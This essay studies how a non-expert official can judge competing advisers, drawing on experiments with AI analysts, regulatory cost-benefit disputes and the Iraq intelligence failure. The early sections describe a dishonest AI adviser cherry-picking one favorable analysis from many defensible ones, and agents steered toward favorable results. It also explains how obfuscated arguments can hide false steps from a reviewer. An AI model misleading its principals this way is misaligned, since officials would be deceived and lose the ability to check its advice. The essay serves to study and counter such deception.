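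AI analysts disagree too, but the reasons can be easier to find. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Anthropic's coding agent ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund and asked them to test six hypotheses. For the hypothesis about growth in trading volume, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most a quarter of a percentage point.

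Gao and Xiao had other AI systems review each agent's report, but the agents' estimates stayed about as spread out as before. The agents converged only after seeing the five top-rated reports, largely by copying them. An official who sees several AI advisers agree should therefore find out whether they have read each other's work. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that results varied even between runs with identical settings, and recommends using models from at least two companies.

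A dishonest adviser can exploit this variation. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets with varying instructions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and others were explicitly encouraged to look for a favorable result. The second group supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs for faulty methods, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

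A can search cheaply for an analysis that supports its claim. Gao and Xiao's experiment cost about $3.50 per run, so if only one defensible analysis in ten supports the claim, A can expect to find one for about $35. Every step in that analysis may be reasonable, leaving B nothing to call false. But B can run the other nine analyses and show the official that A's result is unusual.

Gao and Xiao tried something similar on ten published papers from a leading management journal. One AI agent listed the analytical choices that could have been made for each paper, another removed the invalid ones, and a third ran the remaining analyses. The main result usually kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance. In six of the ten papers, fewer than a fifth of the valid analyses supported the main result at the usual significance level. The papers mostly didn't mention the choices that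 affected the result most, and five contained assurances of robustness that their own data didn't support. This took hours and tens of dollars per paper, so B could do it before a debate.

### Two errors that came out late

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to argue for budget cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and couldn't. He knew something was wrong but couldn't tell what until Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet in 2013. One of its formulas averaged 15 countries instead of 20.

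Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, put the correct average at plus 2.2%. The spreadsheet mistake became famous, but it accounted for only 0.3 points of the 2.3-point gap between the two averages. Most of the rest came from missing years of data and from how Reinhart and Rogoff weighted the countries. A single year in which New Zealand's economy shrank by 7.6% counted as much as 19 years of growth in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake but defended the weighting. A debate that ended with the spreadsheet mistake would have missed the data and weighting choices, which changed the average more.

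This error took three years to come out, mainly because no outsiders had the spreadsheet. AI agents can now attempt such replications quickly, but they would have lacked the spreadsheet too.

In the second case, the opponent never got the model. Britain's Department for Transport announced in August 2012 that FirstGroup had won the contract to run trains on the West Coast main line. Virgin Trains, which held the contract, thought FirstGroup's bid was unrealistic and went to court. While preparing its defense, the department found mistakes in its own calculations, and it cancelled the award in October. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

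The mistakes concerned the size of the loan each bidder had to guarantee in case its business plan failed. Officials had calculated it with a model designed for another purpose, and they confused figures that included inflation with figures that didn't. Virgin could argue that the outcome was wrong, but only the department had access to the model.

The government responded with rules on checking models. A 2013 review by Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior civil servant, recommended that every model behind a major decision have a named senior official responsible for its quality. Under the detailed guidance in the Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015), analysts have to verify a model by checking that it calculates correctly, which should catch a mix-up over inflation. They also have to validate it by checking that it suits the question, which should catch a model built for another purpose.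 Someone outside the team that built the model then reviews those checks.

These rules protect well against honest mistakes. They protect less well against a dishonest adviser, who can write a model that calculates correctly and suits the question, but put the false step in an input that looks reasonable.

### Bad assets that nobody can find

Giving the opponent every document may still not be enough to expose an obfuscated argument. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) show in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* how a bank could hide bad assets in products that its buyers can inspect.

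The bank sorts its mortgages into many classes, for example by region and credit score. It knows that some classes are lemons, whose mortgages will all default. Every other mortgage has a 50% chance of defaulting. The bank packages the mortgages into products and publishes which classes went into each one, but the buyers don't know which classes are lemons.

Suppose each product contains 100 mortgages from different classes and pays in full unless more than 65 of them default. If none is a lemon and defaults are independent, the chance that the product does not pay in full is less than 0.1%. If 30 are lemons, the chance is 45%. Spreading the lemons at random over all the products would put only a few in each and do little harm. The bank makes money by concentrating them in some products, which buyers still price as if they were safe.

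To detect such a trap, a buyer has to notice that certain classes appear together unusually often in certain products. With 1,000 classes, there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 of them. A buyer with unlimited computing power could try them all. Faster methods exist, but Arora and colleagues assume that none is fast enough to distinguish a well-designed trap from a random mixture. This assumption is a conjecture, though cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes that rely on it. It concerns very large portfolios, and a buyer might be able to search a small one.

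In some versions of the model, buyers still can't prove that the bank rigged the products, even after heavy losses.

The bank knows which products contain the lemons, so it is lying rather than making an obfuscated argument. But an adviser from a rival company couldn't expose the deception, even with the full list of products.

Policy analyses can contain the same kind of trap. For example, an agency might count a region as safe if at least 35 of its 100 plants would survive a flood, and let A draw the regions. A knows which plants are weak and could draw the map to get the number of safe regions A wants.

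The trap works so well because the payment disappears all at once when defaults cross a limit. Arora and colleagues also study products whose payment falls a little with each default beyond the limit. A seller can still hide lemons in these products, but the buyer never loses more than the lemons would have cost. An official can apply the same idea by asking for the number of weak plants in the whole country instead of the number of unsafe regions.

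### Changing the inputs and running the model again

The best argument that models are less exposed to obfuscated arguments than written analyses is that B can rerun them. In a sensitivity analysis, someone changes an input and reruns the model to see whether the conclusion changes. Even Pindyck recommends this, and Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes him as saying that a simple sensitivity analysis of the key inputs would be more informative than thousands of random runs.

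Sensitivity analysis would have helped B in the boiler debate. With A's spreadsheet, B can work out how far each figure would have to move, with the others unchanged, to wipe out the net benefit of $400 million:

| Input | A's figure | Figure at which the net benefit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefits | $1,000 million | $600 million |
| Yearly running costs | $150 million | $550 million |
| Price of a filter | $3 million | $5.7 million |
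| Life of a filter | 20 years | 10.6 years |

It would be odd for A to have missed almost three quarters of the running costs. A filter that lasts half as long as A claims is much easier to believe, so B can look up the filter's life first instead of guessing where to start, even though B has learned nothing new about boilers.

Reruns can also expose mistakes in a model's code. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet formula skipped Belgium, among other countries, so anyone who had changed Belgium's growth rate would have seen that the average didn't move. A written analysis has no equivalent test. If A writes that a neighboring state is unlikely to attack because its economy is weak, B can ask what would follow if the economy were strong, but A can make up the answer.

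This advantage disappears if A keeps the model secret, as the Department for Transport did. It also shrinks when several inputs are slightly wrong. Any single figure in the boiler table would have to change by at least 40% to overturn the result, but if all four are 20% worse than A says, the rule loses $55 million a year. B would have to test combinations of inputs, and 20 inputs with two reasonable values each give more than a million combinations. A computer can often run that many, but someone still has to decide which values are reasonable, and A will dispute those choices.

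AI systems can draw up such lists, but it is unclear how consistently they do so. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used one AI auditor to rate the options and analyzed each paper only once, so it could not measure how much the results would change with different agents. The models had probably also seen many of the papers in training, along with some published criticisms of them.

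Any list of decisions can also miss an important one. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues compared their AI analysts' decisions with a fixed list, about a third of 1,120 items weren't on it. In one example, an unlisted decision shifted the conclusion.

Flaws in a model's structure are the hardest to find by changing its inputs. Someone who varies π₁ and π₂ in DICE can't see the effect of adding a T³ term, because that requires a different equation. A's boiler spreadsheet has no cell for the output that plants lose while they fit their filters, so B could change every number in it without learning that this cost is missing.

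## Regulatory impact analyses

Adviser A's boiler spreadsheet is a small regulatory impact analysis. A real one joins several models, so that the result of one becomes an input to the next. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1981, when President Reagan told them to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs.

### From baseline to discounting

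An agency builds its estimate in five stages. For the boiler rule they would be:

1. The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the rule. Some owners would have fitted filters anyway, and the agency shouldn't count those boilers.
2. The compliance cost is what the other owners spend because of the rule.
3. The physical effect is the harm that the rule prevents. An air-quality model works out how much cleaner the air becomes in each district, and health studies turn that into deaths and illnesses avoided.
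4. The money value puts a price on each effect. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, then together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A rule that prevents 100 deaths a year is worth $1,000 million a year, which is the benefit A claims.
5. Discounting, as with the social cost of carbon, lets the agency compare a filter bought now with a death prevented in 2050.

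An error in the baseline is easy to hide because nobody will ever observe what would have happened without the rule. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 boilers would have had filters anyway. If they are typical boilers, costs and benefits both fall by a third, and the rule still has a net benefit of $267 million a year. If they are the dirtiest boilers and account for 60% of the benefits, costs and benefits are both $400 million a year, and the rule has no net benefit.

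### Who reviews the analysis

An agency's own economists normally write the analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews it along with the rule. The public can then comment on the proposal, and the agency must answer the significant comments before it issues a final rule, which opponents can still challenge in court.

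*Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026), by two former OIRA officials, argues that the office is a good reviewer. Its career staff stay on from one president to the next and see analyses from many agencies, so they can correct an agency that pursues its own mission too single-mindedly. But OIRA also works for the president. *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Shapiro, 2025) reports that when an analysis conflicted with the president's preference, the preference almost always won.

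OMB's Circular A-4 contains the main instructions for agencies on regulatory impact analyses. OMB published it in 2003 and first revised it in November 2023 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The revision lowered the discount rate and had agencies count the global effects of climate change, and both changes made regulations look more beneficial. The second Trump administration withdrew the revision almost immediately, restoring the 2003 version and its discount rates of 3% and 7%. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still thinks the circular needs updating (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

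The order requiring that benefits justify costs, which President Clinton reissued in 1993, also remains in force, but *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes how newer policies have weakened it. Agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one, and the savings from the repeals must exceed the new rule's costs, regardless of the effect on benefits. An October 2025 OMB memo dropped the requirement to analyze some repeals. It also cut OIRA's time for reviewing deregulatory rules from 90 days to 28, or to 14 if the old rule is unlawful on its face. Shapiro notes that agencies no longer have to quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom".

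In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on gas turbines without putting numbers on its health benefits, which Fraas and colleagues call a substantial departure from 30 years of practice. The agency said the estimates were too uncertain, but it still estimated what businesses would spend or save. This sets a stricter burden of proof for health benefits than for costs, since the agency still counts uncertain costs in dollars.

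### How exposed these analyses are

A regulatory impact analysis is less vulnerable to obfuscated arguments than a climate model that runs to 2300, mostly because outsiders can check more of it. Anyone can look up the price of a filter, and critics can often redo the calculation because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to publish the data and documents on which a proposed rule relies. Some errors emerge later, when someone asks the owners of regulated facilities what they actually spent.

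The benefits estimate is the weaker part of a regulatory impact analysis. Each step depends on the one before, so an error in the air-quality model carries through to the number of deaths avoided and then to their dollar value. A non-expert official can't check how many deaths a given amount of soot causes. Costs are mostly added up from separate items, so one wrong item distorts the total less. The cost and benefit estimates start from the same baseline, so an error there can affect both.

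A rule whose benefits are ten times its costs will survive almost any single error. The boiler rule won't.

### The vehicle-emissions repeal

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding gave the agency the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars and trucks. The EPA proposed repealing both the finding and the limits in August 2025 and repealed them in February 2026.

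The EPA analyzed much the same standards twice in two years and reached opposite conclusions. Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the results. In 2024 the agency estimated that its two new sets of standards would cut emissions by 8,225 million metric tons by 2055 and bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion. In 2026 it estimated that repealing all the vehicle standards would raise emissions by 8,300 million tons, and three of its four scenarios showed a net benefit from repeal. The two emissions estimates are nearly the same, and most of the disagreement is about which effects to value in dollars, and for how long.

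The draft analysis behind the proposal had 63 pages, compared with about 1,800 for the two 2024 analyses. Chemnick (2025) reported in *Inside EPA’s analysis for killing the endangerment finding* that the EPA did no new modeling and instead adjusted the earlier results. Emails and drafts later showed that 30 of the 63 pages had come from OMB, Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House wrote half of EPA’s cost-benefit analysis for climate rule rollback*. It isn't clear who wrote those pages or whether the writer worked for the government.

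Those 30 pages, labeled Appendix B, proposed a new way to estimate the cost of the standards. Carmakers that beat a standard earn credits, which they can sell to carmakers that fall short. In a competitive market, the price of a credit should show what it costs to tighten the standard a little further. The estimate started from two such costs from the past, $18 for each extra mile per gallon when the standard was about 25 mpg and $116 when it was about 36. A straight line through these two points, extended to much stricter standards, gave a cost of about $18,000 per vehicle for the 2024 standards.

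Linn, Leard and colleagues (2025), who work with Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, rebutted this within eight weeks in *Comment on the Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding*. They reproduced the $116 figure from the accounts of the electric-car maker Tesla, then repeated the calculation for 2023 and got at most $54, although the standard had risen to about 40 mpg. A straight line through the old point gives a cost of $283 for each extra mile per gallon at 54.5 mpg, while using the newer point gives at most $89. With recent data and consistent assumptions, they put the cost per vehicle at $1,800 to $3,600. They also found no evidence that costs rise in a straight line.

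The other big dispute was over how much fuel spending to count. Repealing the standards means people buy more gasoline, and the draft counted only the first two and a half years of that extra spending. The EPA argued that buyers often turn down efficient cars that would save them money, so the cars must have drawbacks that cancel the later savings. It cited research by Linn and Leard, among other support. They replied that buyers in their study would pay $54 for every $100 of lifetime fuel savings, which corresponds to counting about seven years of fuel, while two and a half years would correspond to only $20. Their study also measured what buyers paid when carmakers added fuel-saving technology, so the $54 already reflected any drawbacks.

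This choice can reverse the result. Linn and colleagues simulated an earlier tightening of the standards and found a gain of $24 billion, excluding climate effects. When they imitated the EPA's approach by holding horsepower fixed and counting only four years of fuel savings, they found a loss of $137 billion.

Supporters of the repeal also challenged a step in the argument for earlier rules. The Buckeye Institute (2025), a think tank, objected in its public comment that the EPA had justified those rules partly by savings that Americans could have had without any standards. The institute argued that Congress never authorized the EPA to regulate on that ground.

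### What became of the objections

Critics, then, could say exactly which steps they disputed. The EPA's final rule and its analysis dealt with those steps as follows:

| Disputed step in the draft | Objection | Final analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line through old credit prices gives $18,000 per vehicle | Outdated prices, and no evidence for the line | EPA dropped it |
| Gasoline will cost $1 a gallon less than an official forecast | No source for the $1 | EPA used a published low-oil-price forecast |
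| Carmakers will keep meeting the 2026 standards | The repeal removes those standards too | EPA let the modeled cars get dirtier |
| Only 2.5 years of fuel savings count | Research implies at least seven | EPA kept it, next to results for a car's full life |
| Climate damage has no dollar value | The 2024 analyses gave it one | EPA still gave it none |

The draft valued the harm from extra soot at $2 billion to $4 billion a year, but the final analysis did not put a dollar value on it.

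After these changes, the EPA's own figures no longer clearly supported the repeal. President Trump announced savings of $1.3 trillion. *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) points to a table in the rule that also lists almost $1.5 trillion in costs, mainly for fuel, repairs, insurance and congestion. The result is a net loss of $180 billion, excluding climate and health effects. If oil is cheaper, the result is a net gain of $250 billion. The most favorable scenario assumes cheap oil and counts only two and a half years of fuel costs, for a net gain of $920 billion.

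Even that gain would disappear if the EPA valued the extra emissions. The lowest of its three average estimates of the social cost of carbon in 2023 was $120 a ton. At that rate, the extra 8.3 billion tons would cost $996 billion, ignoring inflation and the timing of the emissions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from August 2026, used a separate model of the car market and found that repealing the standards for light vehicles alone would cost at least $700 billion by 2050.

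These criticisms did not stop the repeal. In the final rule, EPA (2026) stated that it had not relied on "any aspect" of the analysis, draft or final. It argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. If that is right, the costs and benefits don't matter. In a debate, the critics would have won several rounds before learning that the judge, which here was also the agency that made the proposal, was deciding a different question.

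Critics of the EPA's draft rule had less chance to check the arguments that replaced the ones they had refuted. The draft drew on a report by five climate skeptics, but the EPA stopped relying on it after the National Academies and others objected. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026) point out in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the final rule still depends on the scientific conclusion that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter. In July, about 20 states, with cities and environmental groups, complained to the court that this conclusion came from a new analysis "built on previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Menton (2026), a blogger who quotes their motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, thinks the complaint is trivial and a way to stall the case. Whatever the complaint's legal merit, nobody outside the agency could have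 checked the new analysis during the comment period.

### A table of costs per life saved

In 1986, John Morrall, an economist at OMB, published a table in *A Review of the Record* that listed 44 health and safety regulations by cost per life saved. The figures ran from $100,000 for safer steering columns in cars to $72 billion for a proposed limit on formaldehyde in workplaces. Advocates of regulatory reform cited the table for years as proof that some rules were absurd. Stephen Breyer, soon to join the Supreme Court, used a version of it in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*.

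In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling found that many of the agencies' own estimates were far lower than Morrall's. Morrall had discounted future lives at 10% a year and replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones of his own. These two adjustments, which a reader of the table couldn't see, explained most of the gap. Several of the most expensive rules had also never taken effect.

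Discounting at that rate greatly raises the apparent cost per life saved of rules to prevent cancer, which can take decades to appear. A life saved 30 years from now counts as about one seventeenth of a life saved today, so a rule that costs $5 million per life seems to cost $87 million. If the analyst also thinks the agency overstated the risk tenfold, the figure becomes $870 million.

Morrall answered in *Saving Lives* (2003). He defended discounting as standard practice, since the government could save lives sooner by spending the same money elsewhere. He also published a new list of 76 rules, in which the cost per life saved still varied enormously and was still much higher for rules against toxic substances than for safety rules. His lower risk estimates were also defensible in principle, because Nichols and Zeckhauser found many upward adjustments in the EPA's cancer figures.

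So the general pattern may well be right, but Heinzerling's objection still stands. Someone who cited $72 billion per life was unknowingly relying on a discount rate and a risk estimate. A critic could easily find both by comparing the figure with the agencies' own, but nobody published that comparison for 12 years.

### Too much to read

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner argues that a party can control a rulemaking by supplying more technical material than anyone else can handle, which she calls information capture. An agency has to consider every significant comment, and a court may strike down its rule if it doesn't. Parties have reason to file everything, because nothing limits how much they may file and they may be unable to raise an omitted objection in a later lawsuit. Groups that can't afford to read it all drop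 out, and the agency ends up negotiating with those that remain.

Wagner tested part of this with Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Industry filed about 81% of the comments, and public-interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. These numbers don't establish that volume kept public-interest groups away, because many of the rules were obscure and a small group might have skipped them anyway.

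Information capture doesn't need an obfuscated argument, because even a flaw that any competent reader would spot goes unnoticed if no competent reader gets that far. Information capture is a document dump spread over a whole proceeding. Broughel notes that AI changes who can afford to flood a docket, the public file for a rule. Even before chatbots, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake.

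### Many searchers and a court

Public comment is also a defense, because many parties look for flaws at once. If ten commenters search independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. Broughel cites a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 rule-writing offices, nearly all of which reported that comments had led to some substantive change.

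Commenters look for errors that hurt their own interests rather than searching at random. A carmaker looks for steps that overstate the benefits of a standard, and an environmental group looks for steps that understate them. An error that hurts no organized group may get no attention. Because commenters with similar interests check the same steps, ten of them may cover less of an analysis than ten people searching at random.

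Finding a flaw in an agency's analysis matters because a court may strike down the rule over it. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court struck down a rule that let large, long-term shareholders put their own candidates for the board on a company's ballot. The court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits" of the rule. The agency had not properly estimated what companies would spend on opposing such candidates, and it had dismissed the concern that union and pension funds might use the rule to pursue their own aims. A year later, in *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA*, the same court said that when an agency relies on a cost-benefit analysis, one serious flaw in it can be enough to make the rule unreasonable.

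Graham and Noe list several similar later rulings. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. In 2026 a federal court in Texas threw out a rule on merger filings partly because the Federal Trade Commission hadn't shown that its benefits bore a reasonable relation to its costs.

Judicial review is a strong safeguard against flaws that someone can name, but it does little against an obfuscated argument, because the burden is on the challenger to tell the judges what is wrong. Courts can also be too strict. Almost any long analysis has a questionable step, and judges without training in economics have to decide whether it is serious.

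The court's power also depends on the agency having relied on the analysis. The EPA says it didn't, which makes it harder to overturn the repeal by attacking the fuel savings, although opponents can still argue that ignoring the costs was itself unreasonable. The challengers have also contested the repeal on legal and procedural grounds. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported in June that environmental and health groups had sued over the procedures the agency followed.

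### Predicted and actual costs

Once a rule is in force, researchers can compare what the agency predicted with what happened. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson did this for 28 rules in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which covers workplaces, estimates of the cost per unit were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too high about as often as too low. The totals were too high largely because the agencies had overestimated how much pollution or risk the rules would remove. In the boiler case, the agency would have estimated the price of a filter correctly but overestimated how many boilers needed one. This error inflates the benefits along with the costs, so it may not change the conclusion about the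 rule.

A 2005 OMB review of 47 rules found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs in 22 cases, underestimated it in 14 and got it about right in 11. Agencies evidently make large errors in both directions. But the sample is small and includes only rules that someone studied afterwards. The "actual" figures also depend on a guess about what would have happened without the rule, such as how many boiler owners would have bought filters anyway.

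An adviser has only a little reason to fear being caught over a misleading cost estimate, because the estimate is usually checked years after the official has decided, if at all.

### Easier to scrutinize, or just better written

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2026 essay that AI could make government agencies easier to scrutinize. He expects bureaucracy to survive very capable AI and perhaps to grow. Agencies would take in more information, reason about it better, and leave a record that outsiders could follow.

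Broughel replied that this assumes an agency's published reasoning is the reasoning it actually used. He thinks officials often decide elsewhere and treat the public process as a formality. An agency could then use AI to produce a fuller and better-written justification for a decision it had already made, which Caputo calls "scrutability theater". The repeal fits Broughel's account rather well, because the EPA improved its analysis in response to comments but the improved version didn't affect the decision.

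Broughel also expects AI to weaken public comment. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of effort to write, so agencies could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably knew the subject. Once anyone can produce one with almost no effort, agencies may start to discount them all, and people who know the subject will have less reason to write.

Caputo concedes that capability may not bring accountability and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He answers that Congress, courts and the public could use AI too, to check agencies' decisions themselves. Fraas and colleagues want a similar outside check without AI. They suggest that Congress have one of its own agencies, such as the Congressional Budget Office, estimate the effects of major rules and repeals, so that the estimate doesn't come from the people who want the rule.

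AI would help most with the search. Linn and colleagues wrote that the short comment period had kept them from running their model on the 2024 standards, so they had to base their argument on older ones. An AI adviser might have done those runs in time. The EPA could still have said that it hadn't relied on the analysis.

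## Security assessments

Critics of a security assessment often can't read it, whereas critics of the vehicle-emissions repeal could read the EPA's draft, look up its sources and publish a rebuttal within eight weeks. The best-documented case is the October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons, because two official inquiries later examined the secret files behind it. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, published a report in 2005 that includes a chapter on Iraq, the *Case Study*.

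An assessment starts with raw reports, such as an agent's account or a satellite photograph. An analyst interprets them in a short paper, and other analysts draw on that paper for broader ones. The most authoritative product is a National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies review together. Any agency can record a dissent in it. The managers who approve an agency's papers often haven't read the raw reports.

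A National Intelligence Estimate usually takes three to six months. The officials in charge of the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programs had less than three weeks, because Congress was about to debate a war, so they built the draft from existing papers. Analysts from the different agencies had one day together to argue over it. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no sign of a revived nuclear program, no biological weapons and no substantial chemical stockpile.

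### Judgments built on judgments

One cause of the failure was what the Senate Intelligence Committee called *layering*, in which analysts base a new assessment mainly on earlier judgments without carrying forward the uncertainty of those judgments. Building on earlier work is normal and often useful, but it misleads when one paper states as fact what an earlier paper called possible.

The judgment about chemical weapons had at least three layers:

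1. A particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Because of the truck, Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons between depots in the spring of 2002.
3. Because of those movements, Iraq had started making chemical weapons again and had added to its stockpile within the past year.

Readers of the estimate got the third layer of the argument and a stockpile figure of up to 500 metric tons, but weren't told how much depended on a truck. After the war, the agency that interprets satellite images concluded that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

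Analysts also misread the photographs because they didn't know how much satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites had grown. It more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. The analysts saw more activity and inferred that Iraq was doing more, but according to the WMD Commission, much of the increase may have come from taking more pictures.

Suppose a conclusion requires four independent judgments to be right, each with an 80% chance. The chance that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With layering, each analyst treats the earlier papers as settled and gives 80% to the one judgment he adds, so the official who reads the last paper sees 80%.

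The 41% figure assumes that the four judgments are independent and that the conclusion is true only if all four are right. If the judgments are always right or wrong together, the figure is 80%, and if no two are ever wrong at once, it is 20%. If there is a 20% chance that the conclusion is true for some other reason when at least one judgment is wrong, the figure rises from 41% to 53%.

The judgments about Iraq's weapons depended heavily on each other. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and other specialists in chemical weapons (CW) had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a program. Then reports arrived that Iraq was making biological weapons (BW) in trucks, and they reasoned that a country hiding one was probably hiding the other. "Much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence," he said. The confidence about biological weapons came almost entirely from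 the story of one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up.

### What the reader saw

The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programs ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, with a summary of key judgments at the front. The WMD Commission thought the length suggested plenty of evidence and encouraged people to read only the summary. The body included caveats. On page 13, for example, the agencies admitted they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear program than they had before the 1991 Gulf War, but they had already told the reader twice that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

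The reader also couldn't count the sources. Curveball's claims reached American analysts in almost a hundred separate reports, and CIA reports normally didn't show whether they came from the same person as earlier ones. The estimate cited Saddam Hussein's personal interest in buying certain aluminum tubes as a sign that the tubes were for nuclear weapons. The evidence of his interest was a single report by a foreign intelligence service, and two CIA officers who had met with an officer from that service disagreed about what they had been told.

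The President's daily briefing was worse in this respect. Its articles were short, their headlines were sometimes more alarming than the text, and a run of articles on one subject could look like mounting evidence when they all came from one source.

### The aluminum tubes

The aluminum tubes were the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. In early 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, inside a fast-rotating tube called a rotor. On April 10 the CIA reported that such tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program."

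Specialists at the Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, disagreed the next day. The tubes were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and the specialists thought they were more likely meant for rockets, though they couldn't yet identify a rocket that fitted. By May 9 they had identified an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq had made from similar tubes before. International inspectors had recorded more than 66,000 of those earlier tubes at an Iraqi factory in 1996.

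The Senate Intelligence Committee listed the measurements in millimeters. The CIA thought the tubes resembled two old centrifuge designs, Zippe and Beams.

| | Tubes Iraq wanted | Iraq's rocket tubes, 1996 | Closest Zippe design | Beams design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 | 900 | 332 | About 900 |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 69.85 |
| Outside diameter | 81 | 81 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
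| Wall thickness | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 | 3.175 |

The estimate contained a similar table, which the CIA had prepared, but without the column for the rocket. The table also listed the Zippe rotor's wall as up to 2.8 millimeters thick. When Energy Department analysts asked Gernot Zippe, he told them his rotors' walls were never thicker than 1 millimeter.

The CIA's argument had two main steps. The first was that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and every agency agreed that they could, with changes. The second was that they were far too good for rockets, because the alloy was expensive and Iraq had asked for very exact dimensions. The second step was false. Rocket makers in more than a dozen countries use the same alloy. The CIA pointed to a price of up to $17.50 a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted an Energy Department analyst $19.27 for a tube without the exact dimensions. Inexperienced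 engineers who copy someone else's rocket also tend to ask for more precision than they need.

Other evidence also weighed against the centrifuge theory. Iraq would have needed 64,000 end caps and tens of thousands of bearings to turn 64,000 tubes into 32,000 centrifuges, and no report showed it trying to buy these parts.

The CIA had some expert support. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. But its analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, or of the Italian one it was copied from. A CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications, but the agency turned him down in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

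According to a defense of the CIA published by National Review, the agency also consulted a "red team" of people who had built centrifuges, and they found the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. The Senate Intelligence Committee was unimpressed by the outside review it examined. The CIA gave its contractors a stack of its own material on September 16, 2002, and they delivered their conclusions the next day without speaking to any other agency about it.

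The CIA's tests were also flawed. In January 2003 the agency reported that a tube had spun for two hours at 90,000 revolutions per minute, the speed a centrifuge would need. A corrected report in May showed that in 31 tests only one tube had reached that speed without visible damage, and it had run for 65 minutes, whereas a centrifuge has to run for years. A CIA analyst said the agency hadn't invited the Energy Department because "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

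In the estimate, the majority sided with the CIA. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. Administration officials then cited the tubes in public and played down the dissents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. In March 2003, the month the war began, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

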